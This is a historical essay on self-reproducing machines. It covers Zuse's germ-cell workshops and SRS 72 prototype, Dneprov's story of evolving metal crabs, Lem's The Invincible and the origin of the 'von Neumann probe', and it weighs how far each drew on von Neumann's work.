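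Zuse ended by suggesting that a germ-cell could also make computing devices, which might develop until they could carry out "inventions and mathematical developments" better than people. He said this eight years before Good's paper on the intelligence explosion. Unlike Good, he did not argue that each machine would design a better successor, and he gave no warning. He asked his audience to forgive him for letting his imagination run further than usual at a scientific meeting.

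| | Von Neumann | Zuse |
|---|---|---|
| What reproduces | One automaton with its tape | A workshop of different machines |
| Main question | How the logic can work | What the smallest working set of machines is |
| Instructions | On the tape, which the machine follows and copies | Not discussed in 1957; outside the system in 1967 |
| Materials and energy | Finished parts in unlimited supply; energy left out | Raw materials and energy supplied from outside |
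| Size of the offspring | Same as the parent | Can be smaller or larger |
| Source of improvement | Changes to the tape | Growth towards more complex plants, then computers that invent |

### How independent was he?

Taylor and Dorin conclude that Zuse reached his idea independently of the American writer Philip K. Dick, whose 1955 story "Autofac" ends with miniature factory seeds flying off into space, very like Zuse's germ-cell. Comments in Zuse's handwritten notebooks from 1941 persuaded them that he had been thinking along these lines long before the story appeared. Their conclusion concerns Dick, but the 1941 date is even stronger evidence against von Neumann as a source, because he had not yet worked on the subject and Zuse was in wartime Germany.

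Taylor and Dorin do not quote the notebook comments, so it is safer to credit Zuse in 1941 with the general idea of self-rebuilding machinery than with the whole sequence of shrinking workshops. Their next chapter, *More Recent Developments*, dates his first thoughts about self-reproducing machines to the 1950s, and Zuse Institute Berlin's *Assembly Line Self-Replicating Systems* gives 1957. A notebook written at the time is better evidence than either, and the later dates probably refer to work that he presented publicly. His autobiography, *The Computer*, offers some support for an earlier date. It places automation and self-reproducing systems in the chapter on the end of the war, when he was a refugee in the Alpine village of Hinterstein, although the order of topics in a memoir does not establish when he had the ideas.

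By 1957 Zuse could have read the Hixon lecture, Kemeny or Moore. A summary printed with his lecture describes self-rebuilding workshops as a problem already discussed elsewhere, without saying by whom. This may refer to the Americans, or equally to something of his own, since the French version of the summary has "in another essay". Either way, Zuse's lecture shows no trace of the description tape and does not discuss information or control at all. A computer builder who had studied the Hixon lecture would have had every reason to mention the tape.

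Zuse's later comments do not settle the matter. In his autobiography he wrote that "to me" the practical problems were the real bottlenecks. He seems to be contrasting himself with a theorist, but it is Taylor and Dorin who name von Neumann as that theorist. No statement has been found in which Zuse says when he first heard of von Neumann's automata. Nora Eibisch, a conservator who wrote a German book about Zuse's prototype, discusses von Neumann's influence on him alongside his theory of "computing space", in which the universe works like an automaton made of cells. Von Neumann's grid is an obvious model for that theory, but it could have impressed Zuse in the 1960s without having influenced the workshop of 1957.

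Zuse therefore almost certainly came up with the general idea on his own. He probably came up with its 1957 form on his own too, although by then he may have known that others were working on something similar.

### From germ-cell to assembly line

Zuse returned to the subject after about a decade. *Über sich selbst reproduzierende Systeme* ("On Self-Reproducing Systems"), a 28-page typescript (Zuse 1966), prepared the ground for an article he published in 1967. He now admitted that the project looked absurd with existing technology, but he took encouragement from the living cell to continue.

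The article introduced the *Rahmen*, or frame, the environment in which a self-reproducing system can survive. It supplies whatever the system cannot make for itself, which might include raw materials, energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. A system with a simpler frame is more independent. Zuse thought engineers could make progress by radically standardising parts, so that the frame would have to supply fewer kinds.

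This approach lets an engineer list the outside help a machine needs, the equivalent of Butler's bumblebee, and try to shorten the list, rather than argue over whether the machine really reproduces itself. Von Neumann took finished parts for granted, whereas Zuse concentrated on making the parts and suggested keeping information and control outside, in the frame. He acknowledged that people might then question whether the system was self-reproducing, but thought this arrangement would be the most useful in practice.

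He was probably right in practice, because a workshop controlled from outside is easier to build and to stop. But a copy of it does not inherit the instructions, unlike the offspring of von Neumann's automaton, which inherits its tape. So the owner must connect each new workshop to the controller.

*Montagestrasse im Rahmen sich selbst reproduzierender Systeme* ("Assembly Line in the Context of Self-Reproducing Systems"; Zuse, 1969) presents plans and drawings for the first piece of hardware, an automatic assembly line built from standard modules and later called the SRS 72. It was meant only as a beginning, since an assembly line still needs something to make the parts. Zuse signed a seven-page final report, *Montagestraße im Rahmen sich selbst reproduzierender Systeme* (1972), on 30 June 1972, but the work evidently continued, because *More Recent Developments* dates the end of the project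 to 1974. The machine apparently never reached working order, and nobody knows why he gave it up. Eibisch later made it the subject of her doctorate in restoration at the Deutsches Museum in Munich, according to TUM's *I Have Learnt to Ask the Right Questions* (2018).

We can therefore learn little from the prototype about whether a germ-cell could work. Zuse was trying to simplify the mechanical side as far as he could, yet he either could not get even an assembly line for standard parts to work or lost his support before he could finish it. Moore had guessed that his artificial plants might take five to ten years in the best case, and Zuse spent about that long without getting past the first stage.

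### Cases that are harder to separate

After von Neumann's ideas had appeared in magazines, a similar machine in a European book was not necessarily an independent invention. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* ("The Tale of the Big Computer") under a pen name in 1966. In his story, people find that computers maintain computers more reliably than humans do, so they design one that reproduces itself. Like von Neumann's machine, it can also make other types of machine. *Afterword* (2024), a longer version of Taylor's article, notes that von Neumann visited Alfvén's department in Stockholm in 1954 and that the two may have discussed the subject. The visit gave Alfvén a better opportunity to learn of von Neumann's ideas than von Neumann had to learn of Karinthy's, but it doesn't establish that they discussed them.

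A later German-language story, Herbert W. Franke's "Mechanoratten" ("Mechanical Rats"), poses the same difficulty. In Trogemann's retelling, people release small machines into enormous walled rubbish dumps with orders to sort the poisonous waste, build more of themselves from the scrap, and alter their own building plans where the task requires it. When the machines have nothing left to put in order, they break through the walls and start tidying the city. The rats have microprocessors, so the story dates from the 1970s or later, when genetics could have suggested the changeable building plans just as well as von Neumann's work could.

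People can arrive at even the double use of a description without drawing on von Neumann or biology. In the late 1960s Hamish Dewar, a programmer in Edinburgh, wrote a program that prints an exact copy of its own text. In 2021 he recalled that someone had probably asked over coffee whether such a program was possible, and said that biological reproduction had nothing to do with it. His program had two parts, the instructions and a string of characters representing them. Programs with this structure use the string once as a guide for printing the instructions and once as plain text to be copied. Dewar warned that his memory of the period was dim, and a programmer of that time could have picked up the trick from mathematical logic. Still, anyone trying to make something that reproduces its own description soon runs into the same regress as von Neumann, which leads them towards this solution.

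## Runaway machines in Soviet and Polish writing

Two years after Edward Moore warned that artificial plants might fill the oceans, a Soviet magazine printed a story by Anatoly Mitskevich (1919–1975), a physicist who wrote science fiction as Anatoly Dneprov. In the story, metal crabs copy themselves until they have used up all the metal on an island, and then cut one another up for more. In 1964 the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined a planet where the descendants of abandoned machines had destroyed all other life on land. Both works resemble later warnings about runaway replicators, and both appeared late enough that von Neumann could have influenced them.

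Dneprov's story first appeared in 1958, in the eleventh issue of that year's *Znanie–sila* ("Knowledge Is Power"), a popular science magazine. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) reproduces illustrations from the 1958 printing, and a 1985 Bulgarian translation also dates the original to that year. *"Crabs Take Over the Island" by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021), on the review blog Schlock Value, gives the original source as the 1959 Russian anthology *Doroga v sto parsekov* ("A Road of a Hundred Parsecs"), but the anthology reprinted the story.

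*Russian and Soviet Science Fiction in English Translation*, a bibliography by Terra and Philmus (1991), lists the story under three English titles, the earliest from 1968, ten years after the original.

### One crab, then eight

Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* begins with a military engineer called Cookling and the narrator, a lieutenant called Bud, landing on a desert island at the equator with ten crates. Seven hold bars and slabs of iron, copper and zinc, which the two men spread over the island in heaps. The last crate holds a single metal crab. A mirror on its back turns to follow the sun, and the crab crawls back into the light if a shadow falls on it.

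The crab's only purpose is to make more crabs. It cuts up metal with an electric arc and pushes the pieces into its mouth, which is a small workshop. Finished parts come out, and a second pair of pincers assembles them on a platform that slides out from under the body. The arc also turns sand into silicon for the offspring's solar battery. New crabs crawl to the sea for the water they need to charge their accumulators, and can then work day and night.

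By the second evening there are eight crabs, and Cookling explains that they are meant for sabotage. Someone could release one in enemy territory, where its descendants would eat the tanks, guns, aircraft and machinery. He says there will be 64 crabs tomorrow, 512 the next day, and more than ten million after ten days, which will need 30,000 tonnes of metal. Bud asks what happens when they finish the enemy's metal and start eating their own side's. Cookling answers that he could build in a coded signal to stop them at the border.

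His total is far too low. Eightfold growth means that the crabs double three times a day, or once every eight hours. Each crab weighs about three kilograms, so the metal they need is easy to work out:

| Days after release | Crabs | Metal in their bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 kilograms |
| 1 | 8 | 24 kilograms |
| 2 | 64 | 192 kilograms |
| 3 | 512 | 1.5 tonnes |
| 4 | 4,096 | 12 tonnes |
| 6 | 262,144 | 786 tonnes |
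| 8 | 16,777,216 | 50,000 tonnes |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 | 3.2 million tonnes |

The crabs pass ten million by the eighth day and a billion by the tenth. Moore's warning rests on the same billion, since doubling three times a day for ten days and doubling once a year for thirty years both make thirty doublings. Cookling's weight of metal does match his own total of ten million crabs, which at three kilograms each would weigh 30,000 tonnes.

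On the island, the supply of metal stops the growth much sooner. After four days Bud writes that there must be more than 4,000 crabs, if Cookling's calculations are right. That many would contain 12 tonnes of metal, or about 1.75 tonnes for each of the seven crates, already more than a few sailors could have dragged ashore. Dneprov doesn't mention this, but the shortage in his story begins at about the right time. On the fifth day, Bud sees two crabs fight over a piece of zinc, and the winner cuts up the loser and builds a new crab from the remains.

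### How the crabs evolve

The fight delights Cookling, who expects the crabs to improve his design so that he doesn't have to. Bud objects that self-copying machines must all be the same. Cookling replies that a factory cannot make even two identical balls for a bearing, and a crab is much more complicated. Each crab has a device that compares the copy it is making with its own body, not with the first crab, so small errors add up over the generations. Crabs that turn out well use the poor copies as raw material.

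This is copying by inspection, the method von Neumann considered clumsy. In his design, a dent in a part that plays no role in construction disappears in the next generation because the offspring is built from the tape, whereas a crab that uses its own body as the standard would pass the dent on. Bud bends the pincers of a crab that is threatening Cookling, and by Cookling's account, its offspring might have bent pincers too. The crab could also carry a plan and use the comparison only as a check, but Dneprov mentions no such plan.

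The errors could add up quickly. The schooner is due back after twenty days, long enough for sixty generations at the story's pace. If each crab made its copy just 3 per cent longer than itself, the last would be nearly six times as long as the first. Random errors would make some crabs smaller, but the larger crab usually wins a fight, so fighting would favour the errors that increased size.

Cookling has designed the crabs to attack one another when they encounter cobalt, and he throws them some when the metal runs out. The first winners are small, fast crabs with larger mirrors, which run directly on sunlight and have no accumulators. They attack several opponents at once, but they stop moving when the sun goes down, and slow giants half the height of a man eat them. Cookling is displeased, because selection has produced crabs that can survive on this island but are too slow to be useful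 for sabotage.

The men cannot stop the process either. Bud breaks the mirrors of about 150 crabs, but the other crabs use the damaged ones as material. They also open the food tins for their metal. Finally a crab taller than Bud ignores him and seizes Cookling, killing him. Bud realises too late that Cookling has metal teeth. The crabs harm people only to get metal they need, whereas Čapek's robots rebel.

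Dneprov described a danger that Kolmogorov and his critics did not discuss three years later, but he blamed it on the people who would use such machines. The men in the story work for an admiralty and have English names. As Bud lies starving on the beach, he reflects that many clever people use their minds to harm others. He still thinks people could guide the crabs' evolution towards a good purpose, such as extracting metal, though nothing that happens on the island supports this.

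### Where Dneprov could have found the idea

When Bud refuses to believe that the experiment is a test of Darwin's theory, Cookling insists that "it is Darwin we're going to test here". No character mentions von Neumann. Cookling says he got the idea for the crab from lathes. A lathe makes parts for other lathes, so he decided to build a machine that would make a complete copy of itself.

Von Neumann had also started from machine tools, but he saw a problem in them, since a tool seems to have to be more complex than its product. Neither Cookling nor Bud worries about this or asks how the crab can contain a full description of itself, so they have no need for von Neumann's description tape.

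Von Neumann could have influenced Dneprov, since a physicist who read English could have seen the Hixon lecture by 1958. Dneprov is not known to have said what he had read. He evidently followed the subject later. In his 1961 story "The Game", 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass ones and zeros according to rules, and discover the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese without understanding it. Their professor says that the game has answered the question "Can machines think?", which was also the title of the 1960 Moscow volume that contained the Hixon lecture. Dneprov may have owned the book by 1961, but it came out two years too late to influence his crab story.

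Moore's 1956 article is a more likely link. Like Moore's artificial plant, Dneprov's crab works on a seashore and takes its energy from sunlight and its silicon from sand. Moore advised exact copying as a precaution, but Cookling relies on inexact copying and dies as a result. Dneprov would also have found von Neumann's name in the article.

But each of these details has an ordinary explanation. Satellites first carried solar cells in 1958, so the cells were in the news, and sand is the obvious source of silicon. An island suits a story about an experiment that gets out of control, and the crabs still depend on metal that people brought there. Dneprov quite possibly read Moore, but the resemblance does not prove that he did.

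Taylor and Dorin instead see a resemblance to "Second Variety", a 1953 story by the American writer Philip K. Dick. Towards the end of a long war between East and West, the Western side builds killer robots that can repair and manufacture themselves. They become too dangerous for people to go near, so their designers leave them to reproduce alone. The robots then design new kinds that look increasingly human. One character wonders whether they are the beginning of a new species that will replace humanity.

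In both stories, self-copying weapons turn into something their makers did not plan. Dick's robots design their offspring and were built to hunt people, while Dneprov's crabs change by accident and do not target people as such. A Soviet publisher is unlikely to have translated a story about Western weapons in a war against the East, so if Dneprov read Dick's story, he probably found it in an American magazine.

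Dick was not the first to write about such machines either. Taylor and Dorin describe *Automata*, a 1929 story by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, in which machines begin to design their own offspring and people die out. In *The Last Evolution* (1932), by the American John W. Campbell, machines respond to an invasion from space by designing a series of ever better machines. Both stories appeared in American magazines well before von Neumann's lectures, so a reader of such magazines could have learned about evolving machines from several authors whom von Neumann had not influenced.

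Darwin and the lathe are the only sources Dneprov gives in his story, and they are enough to explain it. If he did use Moore, the story would have a weak connection with von Neumann, because Dneprov would have taken Moore's factory on the beach without the logic on which Moore had based it.

### Swarms on Regis III

In Lem's novel *The Invincible*, a spaceship of the same name lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the *Condor*. The crew discover metal units no bigger than insects. Alone, the units are harmless, but when something disturbs them they gather into clouds and produce magnetic fields that can wipe out a person's memory.

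According to the MIT Press Reader's *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, Dr Lauda, a scientist on board, proposes that a ship from another system landed on the planet millions of years ago, and that its crew died but its automata survived. In his account, the automata then fought the planet's native life, and different kinds of automata fought one another. Lem called this evolution of non-living matter "necroevolution".

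Lem's war ends the opposite way from Dneprov's. On Dneprov's island, the giants eat the small crabs that cannot store energy. On Regis III, small machines that need little energy outlast the large and clever ones, though they can do complicated things only in swarms. Dneprov's war lasts for days and Lem's for millions of years, but the main difference is in which traits help a machine survive. A crab wins if it can keep working after sunset, whereas a machine on Regis III that depends on a rare fuel or an elaborate repair shop will eventually run out of what it needs.

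Lem's machines must have been above von Neumann's complexity threshold when they came to Regis III, since they could reproduce and evolve, yet the individual units became simpler. Von Neumann claimed only that complexity could increase above the threshold, so this doesn't contradict him.

Lem says little in the novel about how the automata reproduce. The MIT Press Reader observes that he does the minimum, stating that they could manufacture themselves with changes dictated by evolution. For comparison, it adds that von Neumann imagined metal parts floating on a lake that could assemble themselves. That description is not quite right, because the parts in von Neumann's proposal do not assemble themselves. The comparison is a modern critic's and is not evidence that Lem had the floating parts in mind.

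### What Lem could have taken from von Neumann

The argument that Lem's machines descend from von Neumann's starts with Lem's access to the ideas. By 1964 the Hixon lecture had been in print for thirteen years in English and four in Russian. By his own later account, Lem had been reading about cybernetics since soon after the war, when he read Norbert Wiener in English while working for a scientific seminar in Kraków that received books from North America. *The Book No One Read*, in Nautilus, also connects his work with von Neumann, but through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

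The best evidence would be a statement by Lem about von Neumann's automata. The obvious places to look are *Dialogi* ("Dialogues", 1957) and *Summa Technologiae*, a long study of the future of technology published in the same year as *The Invincible*. A passage about the description tape in *Dialogi* would be especially useful, because in 1957 Lem could have known of the tape only from an English source or from someone who had read one.

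Critics emphasise other subjects in the two books. Karolina Owczarek describes *Dialogi* as a set of conversations about the philosophy of mind and cybernetics between Hylas, a naive enthusiast, and Filonous, a sceptic. The last conversation discusses a centrally controlled state in cybernetic terms. Lem was then very enthusiastic about cybernetics and hoped it could transform human nature, though he criticised some of the book in later editions. A writer could pursue these questions about minds and societies without asking how a machine copies itself.

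*Summa Technologiae* comes closer to the novel. Nautilus describes its core as a mixture of evolutionary biology, thermodynamics and cybernetics. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, an essay on the book, explains that Lem expected machine intelligence to come from evolution rather than design, and thought it might be profoundly alien to people. The swarms of Regis III fit this description well, because nobody designed them and the crew cannot communicate with them.

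Lem's interest in evolution is a reason to doubt that von Neumann was his main source. Von Neumann worked out his machine's logic in detail and left selection aside, while Lem's novel relies on selection and hardly describes the machine.

By the early 1960s, Lem could also have found self-reproducing machines in general books on cybernetics. Taylor and Dorin give three examples:

- Wiener added a chapter on learning and self-reproducing machines to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. He described an electronic circuit that could automatically imitate the behaviour of another circuit, although the circuit it copied took no active part in the process.
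- Gordon Pask, a British cyberneticist, wrote in the same year about how machines might keep evolving. As more of each machine's surroundings came to consist of other evolving machines, he argued, the pressure to change would sustain itself.
- W. Ross Ashby argued in 1962 that reproduction depends as much on the environment as on the thing that reproduces. One of his examples was a yawn, which makes copies of itself in a room full of people.

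Pask's point is very close to the war between automata on Regis III. These authors were not wholly independent of von Neumann, since he and Wiener had exchanged ideas while each was developing his theory. But a reader could pick up the general subject from them without learning about von Neumann's tape.

*Robots Return*, a 1938 story by the American Robert Moore Williams, is also a close precedent. In Taylor and Dorin's summary, people leave a dying Earth with their robots and do not survive the journey, but the robots settle on a distant planet, where they reproduce and evolve. The story is much the same as Dr Lauda's history, and it appeared ten years before von Neumann's Hixon lecture.

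Lem might also have known Dneprov's crabs. In both works, machines that nobody controls compete in an isolated place until they have turned into something new. Lem retells Dneprov's "The Game" in *Summa Technologiae*, so he had come across Dneprov's fiction by 1964, six years after the crab story was published. If he borrowed from anyone, Dneprov is a better candidate than von Neumann. But Lem may not have read the crab story, and he could have developed the idea from the theory of evolution.

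Historians have done little to narrow this down. *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema* ("The Cybernetic Adventures of Stanisław Lem", 2025) remarks that research on Lem's later connections with Polish cyberneticists seems almost non-existent. It discusses his earlier novel *Eden*, whose crew includes a Cyberneticist in charge of the automata. The navigating machine could not make a mistake, but somebody gave it the wrong data, so the rocket crashes. Lem soon drops the subject because the crash has destroyed the automata. His friends, letters and library may provide better evidence than the novels.

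For now, Darwin and general cybernetics are the most likely sources of Lem's *The Invincible*. Lem probably knew that von Neumann had written about self-reproducing machines, since anyone so well read in cybernetics would have come across a reference to that work. But every idea the novel uses could have come from elsewhere.

### Probes that carry von Neumann's name

The machines on Regis III arrived by spaceship and spread only after their owners had died. Other writers proposed sending self-reproducing machines into space on purpose. People now call these machines "von Neumann probes", although von Neumann did not propose them. He left fuel and raw materials out of his theory, and he died in February 1957, eight months before the first satellite went into orbit.

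The idea of a spacecraft that reproduces is older than von Neumann's theory. Taylor and Dorin trace it to the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined hollow globes about ten miles across, each built from an asteroid and housing twenty or thirty thousand people. A globe would capture sunlight and meteoric matter, repair its own shell and build further globes. Bernal suggested that a new globe might form inside the old one, as a crab grows a new shell, or beside it, as a single-celled animal divides. As the globes multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and material until some colony set out for another star. The human crews could supply the plans for new globes, so Bernal, like Karinthy, did not need a description tape.

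The later proposals do derive from von Neumann's work. Michael Arbib, who had designed a self-reproducing automaton with very powerful cells, suggested in 1974 that a civilisation might use such machines to send messages between the stars. A radio signal weakens as it spreads out, but machines that reproduced on the way could form an expanding sphere of constant density.

Arbib proposed that the machines reproduce each time they had travelled a constant distance. Taken literally, this would produce far too many. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so at twenty times the distance the machines would have 400 times the area to cover, but a machine that had doubled at each of the twenty steps would have more than a million descendants. To keep the density constant, the machines would have to double only each time their distance from home had grown by about 41 per cent, so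 the intervals between doublings would get longer.

The American physicist Frank Tipler introduced the name "von Neumann probe" in 1980, in an argument that no other intelligent species has ever existed. He thought any species interested in communicating between the stars would eventually build a universal constructor that could copy itself, and send one to another star. There it would use local materials to make more probes and send them further. Tipler based his conclusion on the fact that we see no such probes.

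Travel would take the probes longer than reproduction. Thirty-seven doublings turn one probe into about 137 billion, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, a probe could cross the Galaxy in about a million years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.

Tipler borrowed von Neumann's idea of a universal constructor as well as his name. He argued that a probe could never become obsolete, because its owners could radio it plans for new devices after it arrived. This works only if the probe is a universal constructor, which Bernal's globes and Dneprov's crabs are not.

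The argument's weak point is its assumption that every species able to send probes would send them. If no probes have come, that shows at most that nobody sent any that reached us and that we would notice. A species might exist and decide against sending them. Dneprov's story illustrates one possible reason, since probes that copy themselves for millions of years would have far more time than his crabs to turn into something their makers did not want.

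In the Soviet Union, Kolmogorov connected space travel with artificial life nearly twenty years before Tipler, but he did not suggest in his lecture that beings elsewhere might send reproducing machines.
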